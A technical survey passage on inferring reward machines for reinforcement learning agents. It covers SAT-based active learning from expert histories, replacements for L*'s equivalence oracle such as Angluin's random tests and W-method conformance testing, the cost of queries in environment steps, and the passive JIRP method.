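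An optional further constraint is that repeating a label has no effect, so if $p$ leads to a state, another $p$ leaves the machine there. The office machine has this property. In the corridor example, the expert heads for cell 2 after the history 1 but for cell 3 after 1, 2, 1. Under this constraint, both histories would lead to the same state if cells 1 and 2 had the same label, so the two cells must have different labels.

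For a grid of 16 cells with four labels and four machine states, the problem has only 128 variables. But there are $4^{16}$ possible transition functions and, with the first cell's label fixed, $4^{15}$ ways to label the other cells, which gives about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ candidates before the learner considers any behaviour.

The solver finds the transitions and labels. A separate IRL step searches for numerical rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal.

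### How much history is enough

The expert's behaviour covers infinitely many histories, so the learner has to stop somewhere. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the machine at most $u$, histories of length

$$|S|\,u^2$$

are enough. The proof cuts out loops, as in the bound on episode length for AFRAI-RL, but it applies the argument to pairs of histories.

If a long negative example $\tau, \tau'$ rules out a candidate, the true machine is in different states after the two histories, while the candidate is in the same state after both. At each step of $\tau$, the environment, the true machine and the candidate are each in some state, and there are at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of these states. Cutting out every loop between repeated combinations, and doing the same for $\tau'$, leaves two histories of at most $|S|u^2$ steps.

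Each shortened history leaves the true machine in the same state as the original did, so the expert still acts differently after one than after the other. The candidate also ends in the same state as before, and that state is the same for both histories. The shortened pair therefore rules out the candidate too, so longer histories can never rule out a candidate that is consistent with all the short ones.

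The 2026 paper's formal statement is weaker than what its proof establishes. The statement is that the constraints have a solution at this depth if and only if they have one at every greater depth, which holds at any depth because the true machine always satisfies them. The proof establishes the more useful result that the set of solutions does not change beyond this depth.

For 16 cells and four machine states, the formula gives a bound of $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. In the experiments, depth 9 was enough when the learner used every history, and most runs needed a depth of at most 13 when it selected histories. With known labels, depth 6 was enough for the same patrol task in the 2025 paper. The bound covers a worst case in which two machines differ only after the agent has passed through every combination, which is far from what happens in simple tasks on small grids.

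The difference matters because the number of histories grows exponentially with depth. The patrol task had 6,895 histories at depth 6 and about 382,000 at depth 9. At that rate, it would have about $10^{149}$ at depth 256.

### Choosing pairs that split the candidates

Most long histories add nothing. If the last few steps leave the machine in the same state, the longer history has the same consequences as the shorter one. The algorithm therefore uses all histories up to a modest starting depth and then chooses longer ones selectively:

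1. It samples some of the candidates that still fit the evidence.
2. For each sampled candidate, it searches at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and lead that candidate to the same machine state.
3. For each pair, it counts how many sampled candidates put the two histories in the same state and how many put them in different states. The smaller number is the pair's score.
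4. It looks up the expert's behaviour for the pairs with the highest scores and adds a constraint wherever the behaviour differs.
5. It runs the solver again. If the remaining candidates differ only in the names of their states and labels, it stops. Otherwise it increases the length by one.

With a sample of 100 candidates, the best possible score is 50. If the expert then behaves differently after the two histories, that eliminates about half of all the candidates.

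Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), proved that when a learner asks yes/no questions to identify one of $N$ equally likely candidates, always choosing the most even split takes on average at most $4 \ln N$ times as many questions as the best strategy. The number can still be large, because even splits may not exist. In one of his examples, each question can single out only one candidate, as with the password, so every strategy needs many questions on average.

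*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) applies the same rule to decision trees, but uses a program to estimate the number of candidates on each side instead of taking a sample. When the splits are nearly even, the method needs about $\log_2 N$ questions for $N$ candidates.

That figure does not apply to reward machines, because only one of the two answers rules out any candidates. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the candidates that merge them are wrong. If it acts the same way, all candidates remain possible. An even split is still the best choice for a single step, but when all candidates are equally likely it removes at most a quarter of them on average, not half.

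This partly explains why the algorithm looks up so many pairs. In the patrol task, it has to reduce 1,152 candidates to the 36 versions of the correct one. Five lookups that each halved the candidates would be enough, but a run from depth 6 to depth 13 looks up as many as 1,750 pairs. The algorithm also chooses 250 pairs at a time from one ranking, so many of them may eliminate the same candidates.

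The learner keeps every candidate machine that fits the expert's behaviour, so it doesn't use L\* and nobody has to confirm a hypothesis. If only one candidate is left, it must be correct, provided the expert's policy is exact and the solver allowed enough machine states. With too few states, the last candidate could be a small machine that longer histories would have ruled out.

### Two tasks on a 4×4 grid

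Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on two tasks in a grid where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In the first, the robot goes back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. In the second, it patrols four rooms in a fixed order.

| | Pick and drop | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Depth needed with all histories | 9 | 9 |
| Starting depth for the active method | 3 | 6 |
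| Candidates at that depth | over 150,000, of which 10,000 kept | 1,152 |
| Versions of the correct machine | 12 | 36 |
| Pairs looked up per depth | 250 | 250 |
| Trials | 15 | 30 |
| Larger sample of candidates | 100: all trials correct by depth 12 | 200: 96.6% correct by depth 13 |
| Smaller sample of candidates | 50: correct by depth 18 | 100: 83.3% correct by depth 13 |
| Random pairs | no useful constraints by depth 20 | 378 candidates left on average |

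The 36 versions of the patrol machine differ only in how the states and labels are named. The start state and the first cell's label are fixed, which leaves six ways to name the other three states and six ways to name the other three labels. In both tasks, the learner also grouped the cells correctly without ever seeing a label. Changing the shapes of the patrol rooms made no difference.

Random pairs did badly even though they came from the same expert and the learner could look up the same number, so the improvement comes from how the pairs are chosen. The sample size also matters, because a score based on 50 candidates only roughly predicts how a pair would split thousands of them.

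The active method also saved memory and time on the patrol task:

| | All histories, depth 9 | Active method, depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the SAT solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

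The memory comparison somewhat overstates the active method's advantage. In the run with all histories, Shehab and colleagues grouped the 414 million negative examples by final cell and gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 from each group, at most 80,000 in total. A program that sampled the examples as it went along would not have needed to store 24.76 GB.

The active method spent 2,417 seconds in the solver, 2,350 of them on the first solution at depth 6. The later rounds together took about a minute, so the starting depth now accounts for most of the running time, followed by the search for good pairs. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the unknown labels, since the solver took less than a second on the patrol task when the labels were known.

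### Machines that behaviour cannot separate

Even with unlimited history, the learner can recover the machine only up to *policy equivalence*. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every state after every possible history. Machines that give the same rewards on every label sequence are policy-equivalent, and so are the two office machines that differ by a potential.

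Some policy-equivalent machines also have different numbers of states. In the 2025 paper, a robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then another, while avoiding a bad one. If it succeeds, it earns a reward of 1 on every step from then on, but if it passes through the bad configuration, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. The robot can't change its reward after either event, so the expert then moves at random. The true machine has four states, but the learner found one with three that merges the success and failure states.

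The smaller machine can still account for the expert's avoidance of the bad configuration. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of about 100. A machine can therefore give a reward of about 100 on success and 0.2 on failure, and nothing afterwards.

When the solver had to use four states for this task, it found more than 1,000 solutions at depth 8. Shehab and colleagues take this as a sign that the learner needs longer histories. Longer histories may remove some of the solutions, but they can't identify the true machine, because the expert never behaves differently in the two states that the smaller machine merges. This is also a problem for the active method's stopping rule, since several policy-equivalent machines that are not renamings of one another may remain. The 2026 paper suggests stopping once all the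 candidates are policy-equivalent, but leaves the test for this to future work.

Policy equivalence also depends on the environment. In the corridor where coffee always comes after mail, an expert acts the same way whether or not the reward machine requires the mail. A robot that used the learned machine in another building might skip the mail room.

### When the expert's policy has to be estimated

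The 2026 paper assumes the learner can look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. In its experiments, a program computed these probabilities from the true reward machine. With a real expert, the learner would have to estimate them by recording what the expert does when the same history occurs many times.

The 2025 paper gives a test of whether two estimated policies really differ. Suppose there are four actions, the learner accepts a 5% risk of error, and the observed probabilities differ by 0.1 in total, for example 0.30 against 0.25 for one action and 0.20 against 0.25 for another. The test then needs about 5,060 visits to the same state after each history. Long histories rarely repeat that often in a random environment.

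In a simpler stacking task without the bad configuration, two different machines fit the data after 5,000 demonstrations, and it took a million to identify the true one. In the task with the bad configuration, two machines still fit after a million demonstrations. The pair of histories that would distinguish them passes through the bad configuration, after which the expert moves at random and seldom produces the right continuation.

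A false negative example is more harmful than a missing one, because it can rule out the true machine by itself. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the negative examples were false, and no machine satisfied them all. Shehab and colleagues therefore switched to MAX-SAT, which looks for a machine that satisfies as many examples as possible. It found two machines, the same two that remained when the researchers removed the false examples by hand.

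They also applied the method to 200 recorded paths of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With at most two states, it found a single machine, which switches state when the mouse reaches the water. This fits biologists' earlier observation that the mice first look for water, then explore or go home. The rewards fit much less well. The policy they imply was 2.66 away from the mice's estimated behaviour, compared with 2.97 for moving at random.

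The two results can differ because they rest on different assumptions. The learner can find the machine's transitions if the expert's behaviour depends on the history only through a finite number of states, even if the expert is bad at the task. Finding the rewards also requires the expert to be optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, which mice are not. The weaker assumption has a drawback too, because an expert that cannot see everything may remember past events to work out where it is, and the learner would then build that memory into the reward machine.

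## What takes the place of the equivalence oracle

Unlike Shehab and colleagues' learner, L\* needs someone to confirm its hypothesis. A teacher who has the correct automaton can give an exact answer. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) uses such a teacher to help language models learn regular expressions. The teacher turns the proposed and the correct expression into automata, then builds a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. If the third automaton accepts nothing, the proposal is correct. Otherwise, any string it accepts is a counterexample. For the office machine and the first hypothesis, "always 0", the method only has to search three combinations of states, and the shortest counterexample is mco.

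An agent in an environment has no such automaton, so it needs a substitute for the equivalence oracle. A "yes" from a substitute means that the search for a counterexample has ended and the learner keeps its hypothesis. When rewards are deterministic, the substitutes differ mainly in how strongly a "yes" indicates that the hypothesis is correct.

| Stand-in | Assumption | What a "yes" guarantees | How it fails |
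|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the log | deterministic rewards | the hypothesis fits every stored trace | no stored trace exposes the error |
| Acting on the hypothesis | the agent keeps following the best policy for its hypothesis | in the long run, the policy earns what the hypothesis predicts | rewards that the policy never reaches stay hidden |
| Random exploration | every attainable sequence keeps some chance of occurring | nothing at any fixed time, though every attainable error appears eventually | the wait may be far too long |
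| An expert's threshold | the expert's figure is not above the true optimum | the predicted value is at least the expert's figure | a wrong machine may reach the figure too |
| Random sampling | independent tests from one fixed distribution | with high probability, errors are rare under that distribution | the error lies on sequences that the tests seldom include |
| Conformance testing | the true machine has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis, and the agent can carry out every test | the hypothesis is correct | the true machine is larger than assumed |

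### A wrong hypothesis that nothing contradicts

Searching the log requires no environment steps, so it makes sense to do it first, as Gaon and Brafman's agent does. But the search can only show whether the hypothesis fits past experience. When L\* proposes "always 0" for the office machine, the agent has tried all nine sequences of two labels and earned nothing, so the hypothesis fits the log.

Acting on this hypothesis does not expose the error either. If it predicts a reward of 0 for every action, a greedy agent has no reason to produce the sequence m, c, o. The agent may keep walking into the same wall and receive the reward it predicted each time. R-max's optimism doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the agent try every action in every cell but not in every order.

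Random behaviour does better. If the agent can produce any label at will and picks three at random, it hits m, c, o once in 27 attempts on average, and 80 attempts give it a 95% chance of success. Adding a little randomness to a greedy policy helps much less. Suppose the agent repeats one label and picks a random one 10% of the time. The favoured label then has a probability of about 0.933 and the other two about 0.033 each. Since m, c, o contains each label once, its probability is the same whichever label the agent favours:

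$$0.933 \times 0.033 \times 0.033 \approx 0.001,$$

or about once in 960 attempts. In a building the events are several steps apart, so the agent would need even longer.

The convergence theorems for Gaon and Brafman's agent and for AFRAI-RL rely on this kind of exploration, but they don't establish when an agent can stop exploring.

An expert's threshold catches this error immediately, because any positive figure rules out "always 0", but it doesn't supply a counterexample. More detailed knowledge could supply one. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher can check a proposal against properties it knows to be true, without having the target itself. A designer who knows only that a robot should earn something for fetching mail, then coffee, and then going to the office can run "always 0" on that sequence and see that it fails.

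### Angluin's random tests

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes how a learner can replace equivalence queries with random tests. The learner chooses an error rate $\varepsilon$ that it will tolerate and a risk $\delta$ of exceeding it. For the $i$-th equivalence query, it draws

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

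random sequences and, like the sampling teacher of Hsiung and colleagues, accepts the hypothesis if none of them contradicts it.

For an error rate of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the first query takes

$$\frac{2.996 + 0.693}{0.01} \approx 369$$

tests. Each later query takes about 69 more, so three queries take at most 369 + 439 + 508 = 1,316 tests.

The proof is short. If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sequences, a single test misses the error with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. All $q_i$ tests miss it with probability at most

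$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon q_i} \le \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

Summed over all queries, the probability of accepting a bad hypothesis is at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \dots = \delta$. The term $i \ln 2$ makes the sum converge, which is necessary because a learner that makes more queries has more chances to accept a bad hypothesis. Each query also needs new tests. Old traces have already shaped the hypothesis, so its agreement with them is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

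On random three-label sequences, "always 0" has an error rate of 1/27, or 3.7%, so its chance of passing 369 tests is less than one in a million. The password machine, however, rewards only one secret sequence of ten labels. On random ten-label sequences, "always 0" is wrong once in 59,049, so it passes 369 tests 99.4% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because an error rate far below 1% makes the hypothesis approximately correct, but the hypothesis is useless because it misses the only sequence that earns a reward.

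Angluin uses a similar example to show that approximate learning can be much easier than exact learning. If the target is a single secret string of $n$ bits, a learner with only equivalence queries may need $2^n - 1$ of them. A learner with random samples needs only a number of samples that grows linearly in $n$. If the secret hasn't appeared in the samples, the learner can name any other string that hasn't appeared, because both strings are probably rare. But an agent looking for a sparse reward fails its task if it misses the rare string. The tolerated error has to be smaller than the frequency of the reward in the tests, and a learner that has never seen the reward doesn't know that frequency.

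The length of the random sequences also matters. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin’s L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, generate them by adding random letters one at a time and stopping with a fixed probability $\mu$ before each. If the agent sees the reward at every step, such a sequence exposes "always 0" on the office machine with probability

$$\left(\frac{1-\mu}{1+2\mu}\right)^3,$$

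since the machine has to advance three times before the sequence ends. With an average length of one label ($\mu = 0.5$) this is 1.6%, and with an average of nine ($\mu = 0.1$) it is 42%. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues likewise found that the learner did well only if the sequences were long enough to cover a relevant part of all possible sequences.

They mainly study what happens when some answers are wrong. With noise, there may be no finite automaton that fits every answer, so they limit the number of rounds. When the errors were random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy answers were. But the learner also picked up the pattern in errors that the researchers generated with a counter. An agent with randomly faulty labels might therefore do better to stop early than to try to resolve every contradiction.

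### When the policy chooses the tests

Angluin's guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the tests. In reinforcement learning, that distribution changes whenever the agent's policy does.

If the agent that repeats one label and explores 10% of the time uses its own three-label episodes as tests, the hypothesis "always 0" has an error rate of only 0.1% and passes 369 tests about 68% of the time. The same hypothesis almost never passes when the test labels are uniformly random. Both results are valid, but each applies to the behaviour that generated its tests.

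An agent could instead test each hypothesis with a fixed exploratory policy and then train another policy on it, but a low error rate under the first policy implies little about the error rate under the second. Suppose the exploratory policy chooses uniformly among four actions and an episode has $T$ steps. Any other policy can make a particular sequence of actions and outcomes at most $4^T$ times as likely, so its error rate can be up to $4^T$ times as high. For $T = 10$, the factor is about a million. To be sure of an error rate below 1% under every policy, the agent could tolerate an error rate of only about $10^{-8}$ under the exploratory policy, and the first query would take 387 million episodes.

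Some learners in effect run a sampling test without fixing the policy. In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, the equivalence query ends after a set number of episodes without a counterexample, and the agent keeps training throughout. Suppose rewards are deterministic, and let $e_j$ be the probability that episode $j$ exposes an error, given the policy at that point. The chance that the $e_j$ add up to 3 or more and the agent still finds no counterexample is at most $e^{-3}$, about 5%. After 300 episodes without a counterexample, one can therefore be 95% confident that the *average* error rate over the policies the agent followed was below 1%. The final policy may have a higher error rate, particularly if the policy changed a lot near the end.

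### Conformance testing

Conformance testing comes from engineering, where a tester checks whether a device behaves like its specification. Here the hypothesis is the specification and the unknown reward machine is the device. The learner computes a list of tests, called a *test suite*, from the structure of the hypothesis, rather than drawing tests at random.

No finite test suite can rule out every wrong hypothesis. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has $N$ labels, some machine agrees with the hypothesis for $N$ labels and differs afterwards. The tester therefore has to assume something about the true machine, usually that it has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis. A suite that catches every wrong hypothesis under this assumption is called *$k$-complete*.

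The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow discovered independently in the 1970s, builds such a suite from three sets of sequences:

- $P$ contains a sequence that leads to each state of the hypothesis, including the empty sequence for the start state;
- $I^{\le k+1}$ contains all sequences of at most $k+1$ labels;
- $W$ contains suffixes that together tell any two states of the hypothesis apart.

The suite consists of every combination of the three,

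$$P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

If the true machine passes the tests, the sequences in $P$ lead it to at least as many different states as the hypothesis has. At most $k$ states are left, so each is at most $k$ labels away from a state that $P$ reaches. Adding one more label covers every transition, and the suffixes in $W$ check where each transition leads.

The hypothesis "always 0" has only one state, so the suite is every sequence of up to $k+1$ labels. The office machine has two more states than this hypothesis. With $k = 2$, the agent runs 27 three-label sequences, including mco, so it is sure to find the error, whereas 80 random sequences find it only 95% of the time. With $k = 1$, the suite consists of the nine two-label sequences, and "always 0" passes them all. The agent doesn't know how many extra states the true machine has, so it can't be sure that its $k$ is large enough.

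For the correct three-state machine, $P$ can be $\{\varepsilon, \text{m}, \text{mc}\}$ and $W$ can be $\{\text{o}, \text{co}\}$. The suite then has at most

$$3 \times (1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k+1}) \times 2$$

sequences. That is 24 for $k = 0$, 240 for $k = 2$ and about 1.6 million for $k = 10$. The number of labels matters even more. Ten events allow 1,024 labels, and the suite for this small machine and $k = 2$ would have about 6.4 billion sequences.

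Conformance testing can find some errors that an agent acting on its hypothesis would never notice. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the agent gets a reward of 5 instead of 1 at the office if it has picked up the mail three times in a row before the coffee. The suite for $k = 1$ has at most 78 sequences and includes mmmco, because m is in $P$, mm is an infix of two labels and co is in $W$. If the higher reward required ten pickups in a row, the agent would need $k = 8$ and up to 177,144 sequences.

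### Cheaper suites, and whether anyone has used them on reward machines

It is rarely sensible to assume that $k$ is small. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes/no variable in a system can double its number of states. They change the assumption instead of the tests, showing that the W-method and several of its relatives also catch every error in a much larger class of machines, those in which every state is at most $k$ labels away from a state that $P$ reaches. A machine may have any number of states as long as it meets this condition.

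The new assumption can greatly reduce the number of sequences required. Suppose a delivery in the office earns a higher reward once the agent has switched on a lamp, and the hypothesis leaves out the lamp. The true machine has six states and the hypothesis has three, so the usual assumption requires $k = 3$ and up to 2,046 sequences over the four labels. But the agent can switch on the lamp at any stage, so each extra state is one label away from an old one. Under the new assumption, $k = 1$ and 126 sequences are enough. With two lamps that each change the reward, the true machine has 12 states, and the usual assumption requires up to 73 million sequences, compared with 936 under the new one. The result does not help when the extra states form a long chain, as they do with a password or ten pickups in a row.

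Another approach is to leave out labels that probably don't matter. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives the example of a coffee machine with four buttons, two of which do nothing in any state of the hypothesis. Leaving these two out of the infixes reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12. On "always 0", however, no label changes the state, so this rule would discard every label, including m and c. Because such guesses can be wrong, Kruger and colleagues combine several suites and choose more often from those that have found counterexamples. The gain was limited on small and medium-sized models, but the method learned large industrial models that could not be learned before.

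Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) come closest to addressing the problem of attainable sequences. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, they study systems in which an invalid input produces an error, and so does every later input. They give the learner a language $\mathcal{L}$ of sequences that may be valid and cut each test off just before it leaves $\mathcal{L}$. Attainability works the same way, because if the environment can't produce a sequence, it can't produce any longer sequence that begins with it. In the corridor with the mail room in the middle, a test that starts with c would be dropped, and mco would be cut to mc, since the agent passes the mail room again on its way back. However, the bound $k$ would then apply to a machine that also tracks which labels are possible, and this machine may be larger than the reward machine.

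Their largest model had 115 states. With full knowledge of the valid sequences, the learner needed 8,368 input symbols on average. The version without $\mathcal{L}$ found 73 states before it reached the limit of a million symbols, and ordinary L# found 27. These figures exclude the symbols needed to confirm that the final model was correct, because the experimenters knew the correct model and stopped as soon as the learner had found it. An agent would have to run the last test suite to the end. False knowledge can also lead the learner to a wrong model. On models of the security protocol TLS, this happened in between 56% and 100% of runs when $\mathcal{L}$ broke the assumption that the algorithm relied on. A version that uses $\mathcal{L}$ only as a hint always found the right model.

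Nobody seems to have used any of these suites to learn a reward machine. Rens and colleagues mention that a complete suite exists if the number of states is bounded, but they let the agent act at random instead and call this a weaker kind of conformance testing. The automata-learning library AALpy already includes the W-method, and its developer has worked on reinforcement learning. But *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) uses learned automata to handle partial observability, keep training safe and model environments, not to recover rewards. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata and to automata that compute integers. Automata that compute integers can express rewards that depend on an unbounded count, which no reward machine can.

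Running the tests is likely to be difficult because each one is itself a membership query, which the agent has to answer by acting. Rens and Raskin note that when actions have random effects, even a complete suite gives certainty only "with probability one", since no fixed number of attempts guarantees that the agent will have produced a given sequence. Still, for a task with a few labels, a suite of 27 or 78 sequences seems feasible, especially if the agent can plan each one as Rens and colleagues' agent does.

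### Whether an error the agent never meets matters

An agent that stays in the same environment loses nothing by using a hypothesis that, like the two-state machine in the corridor, is wrong only on unattainable sequences.

An error on attainable sequences that the agent happens to avoid may cost it something, depending on the direction of the error. Suppose the hypothesis never predicts too little, and the agent's policy $\pi$ is optimal for the hypothesis and earns what it predicts. Write $V$ for the true value of a policy, $V_H$ for the value under the hypothesis and $\pi^*$ for the policy that is really the best. Then

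$$V(\pi) = V_H(\pi) \ge V_H(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi^*),$$

so the agent's policy is optimal. For example, the hypothesis may wrongly predict a reward for coffee from a distant annex. If there is a better coffee machine nearby, the agent never goes to the annex and the mistake costs it nothing.

Predicting too little reward is the dangerous error. The agent that believes in "always 0" correctly predicts the rewards for its own behaviour, but it earns nothing in a building where it could earn a reward on every round. An agent that only needs to perform well in its present environment should therefore use its tests to look for rewards that the hypothesis does not predict.

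The other errors can matter because environments change. If the nearby coffee machine breaks, the agent starts going to the annex and gets no reward there. If someone opens a door from the office directly to the coffee machine in the corridor, the two-state reward machine leads the agent through it without the mail. An agent that is still learning gets a counterexample from the first unrewarded delivery. But if someone has stopped the learning and copied the reward machine to a hundred robots, they will all keep making the same mistake.

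Errors also matter when people read the machine as a specification. A reviewer might ask whether the robot can earn a reward without visiting the mail room. The two-state machine wrongly implies that it can, although it fits every reward observed in the corridor. If invented answers about impossible sequences have added states to the machine, a reader could also mistake those states for part of the task.

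For these uses, the machine should come with a record of the sequences for which there is evidence. Kruger and colleagues (2026) use a suitable notion of equivalence, in which two machines are *$\mathcal{L}$-equivalent* if they give the same outputs on every sequence in $\mathcal{L}$. A learned reward machine could include a description of its $\mathcal{L}$ and mark all transitions outside it as unknown. If the building changed, the agent would know which transitions to test before relying on them.

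Even an exact equivalence oracle compares the hypothesis only with the rewards the environment gives. Suppose the designer wants one reward per round, but the program doesn't return to the start state after a delivery. Every later visit to the office then gives a reward of 1 again, and the agent learns to walk in and out of the door. The oracle accepts a hypothesis only if it reproduces this mistake. The designer can find the mistake by reading the learned machine, where the label o in state $u_2$ gives a reward of 1 and leads back to $u_2$ instead of $u_0$.

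## What the queries cost in practice

The bounds on L\* count queries, but an agent pays for its answers in environment steps. The total cost is roughly

$$\text{queries} \times \text{attempts per query} \times \text{steps per attempt}.$$

Only the first factor has a polynomial bound. The number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, so an efficient learner may still need millions of steps.

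### From queries to environment steps

In the robot world of Gaon and Brafman, a move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time. If a query requires ten correct moves in a row, an attempt succeeds with probability $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$, or once in about 165 attempts. After a wrong move the agent explores until the trial ends, and a trial lasts up to 60 steps. One answer can therefore take about 9,900 steps. A thousand such answers would take about 10 million steps, and the full run of 25 million is enough for about 2,500. The agent learns about the grid during the failed attempts, so those steps aren't all wasted.

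The agent makes most of its moves after it has already made a mistake. If it could reset as soon as it went wrong, an attempt would take 2.5 moves on average, and getting the answer would take about 411 moves and 164 resets.

If the query is about labels, a failed move doesn't have to end the attempt. Suppose a failed move leaves the robot where it is and uneventful steps don't count. The robot then tries again, and ten moves take $10/0.6 \approx 17$ steps. So the same ten moves can take 17, 575 or 9,900 steps, depending on what counts as a mistake and whether the agent can reset. Gaon and Brafman get a small part of this reduction because their automaton learner ignores actions that have no effect, such as bumping into a wall, though slipping sideways still spoils a sequence.

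The number of queries can also grow exponentially with the number of propositions, because $k$ propositions allow $2^k$ labels. For example, a building with ten separate rooms and one proposition per room has 1,024 possible labels. Only 11 of them ever occur, one for each room and the empty label, because the agent can't be in two rooms at once. If the designer lists these 11 in advance, a three-state machine has 33 transitions instead of 3,072.

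### When the agent gives up

Since some sequences are impossible, the agent has to stop trying at some point. If each attempt succeeds with probability $a$ and the agent gives up after $C$ attempts, it wrongly answers "no" with probability

$$(1-a)^C.$$

With the cap of 500 episodes that Xu and colleagues use in AFRAI-RL, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a false "no" |
|---|---|
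| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 61% |

The formula assumes that $a$ stays the same, but AFRAI-RL's agent trains on the query while trying to answer it, so $a$ should usually rise. However, $a$ can fall if the agent learns a shortcut that adds a wrong label.

For Gaon and Brafman, "no" means "no reward", so giving up on a sequence leads to a wrong answer only if the sequence earns a reward. The finished L\* table for the office machine contains 48 different sequences, of which seven earn a reward. The agent has already seen one of these, the counterexample mco, so it can wrongly answer "no" for the other six. If each has an 8% chance of a false "no", the chance of at least one false "no" is about 40%.

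When $a = 0.005$, raising the cap from 500 to 919 attempts reduces the risk of these errors from 8% to 1%. But a query about an impossible sequence can use every attempt. With 800-step episodes, as in two of the AFRAI-RL tasks, one such query can take 400,000 steps at a cap of 500 and about 735,000 at a cap of 919.

### How one false answer adds states

Suppose the agent gives up on mcco, which is mail, two coffees and the office, and L\* records a reward of 0 instead of 1. This answer fills two cells of the table for the office machine, because mcco is both row mc with suffix co and row mcc with suffix o. Three rows now look like this:

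| Row | m | c | o | co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mc | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| mcm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| mcc | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

All three should be 0, 0, 1, 1. Row mcm no longer matches any row in the upper part of the table, so L\* moves it there as a fourth state. Its extensions add 12 cells and 11 new sequences to query. Row mcc now matches the row of m, so under the new hypothesis a second coffee makes the agent lose the first.

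If the agent later produces mcco and corrects the cell, as AFRAI-RL's agent does, rows mc and mcm become equal again and the extra state disappears, but the agent has already used steps on the 11 queries.

If the false answer is not corrected, the learner has to find a machine that gives the usual rewards except after exactly m, c, c, even if every other answer is right. That machine needs seven states, the three ordinary ones plus four that track whether the history so far is empty, m, mc or mcc. In general, one false answer about a sequence of length $\ell$ can add as many as $\ell$ states, and the learner then has to query every label from each added state.

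### What the cases report

The published cases make it hard to check these estimates, because few of them report queries and steps together.

| Case | Reported query effort | Attempts per query | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaon and Brafman, bandit | no count | one | 4 million per run |
| Gaon and Brafman, robot world | no count | up to $k$, value not given | 25 million per run |
| Rens and colleagues, treasure map | 835 queries | agent follows a plan until it succeeds | 507 per episode |
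| Rens and colleagues, cube | 850 queries | agent follows a plan until it succeeds | 75 per episode |
| Xu and colleagues, five tasks | no count | up to 500 episodes | 170,000 to 4 million until convergence |
| Dohmen and colleagues | less than a minute of computing | a fixed number of episodes | not given |
| Hsiung and colleagues | about $0.2114\,N\ln N$ comparisons for $N$ sequences | none needed | none |
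| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, patrol | up to 1,750 pairs of histories | none needed | none |

Only Rens and colleagues report both a query count and a step count for a learner that acts in an environment. Their steps per episode include everything the agent did, so they don't show how many steps it took to answer one query.

The last two cases need no environment steps because a program with access to the reward machine supplied the answers. A person answering instead would need about four hours to make the comparisons for a table of 1,000 sequences, at ten seconds per comparison.

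### JIRP: learning from whatever happens

A passive learner makes no queries, so it avoids their overhead. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces JIRP, the main passive alternative to these methods. Its agent trains with the current hypothesis and stores every episode whose rewards contradict that hypothesis. The learner then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits all the stored episodes.

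A SAT solver searches for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, until one fits the data. The convergence proof depends on this machine being a smallest one, because a learner that accepted larger machines could keep producing new ones that only memorise the stored episodes.

On the office machine, JIRP might proceed as follows once the agent has stumbled on its first reward:

| Newly stored trace | Smallest machine that fits | What the agent finds next |
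|---|---|---|
| m, c, o earns 0, 0, 1 | one state: o always earns 1 | o earns 0 |
| o earns 0 | two states: o earns 1 after c | c, o earns 0, 0 |
| c, o earns 0, 0 | two states: o earns 1 after m | m, o earns 0, 0 |
| m, o earns 0, 0 | three states | |

Several three-state machines still fit at this point. They differ, for example, in what happens after a delivery, and later episodes have to determine which is correct. L\* needed only one counterexample for this machine, but it also needed 48 membership queries.

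JIRP's agent didn't have to choose its experiments, because each wrong machine predicted too much reward. If the machine predicts that o always earns 1, the agent walks straight to the office and doesn't get the reward. If it predicts a reward for coffee alone, the agent fetches coffee and gets nothing. Acting on a hypothesis that predicts too much reward tests it without a separate experiment, but with both JIRP and L\*, acting on one that predicts too little doesn't.

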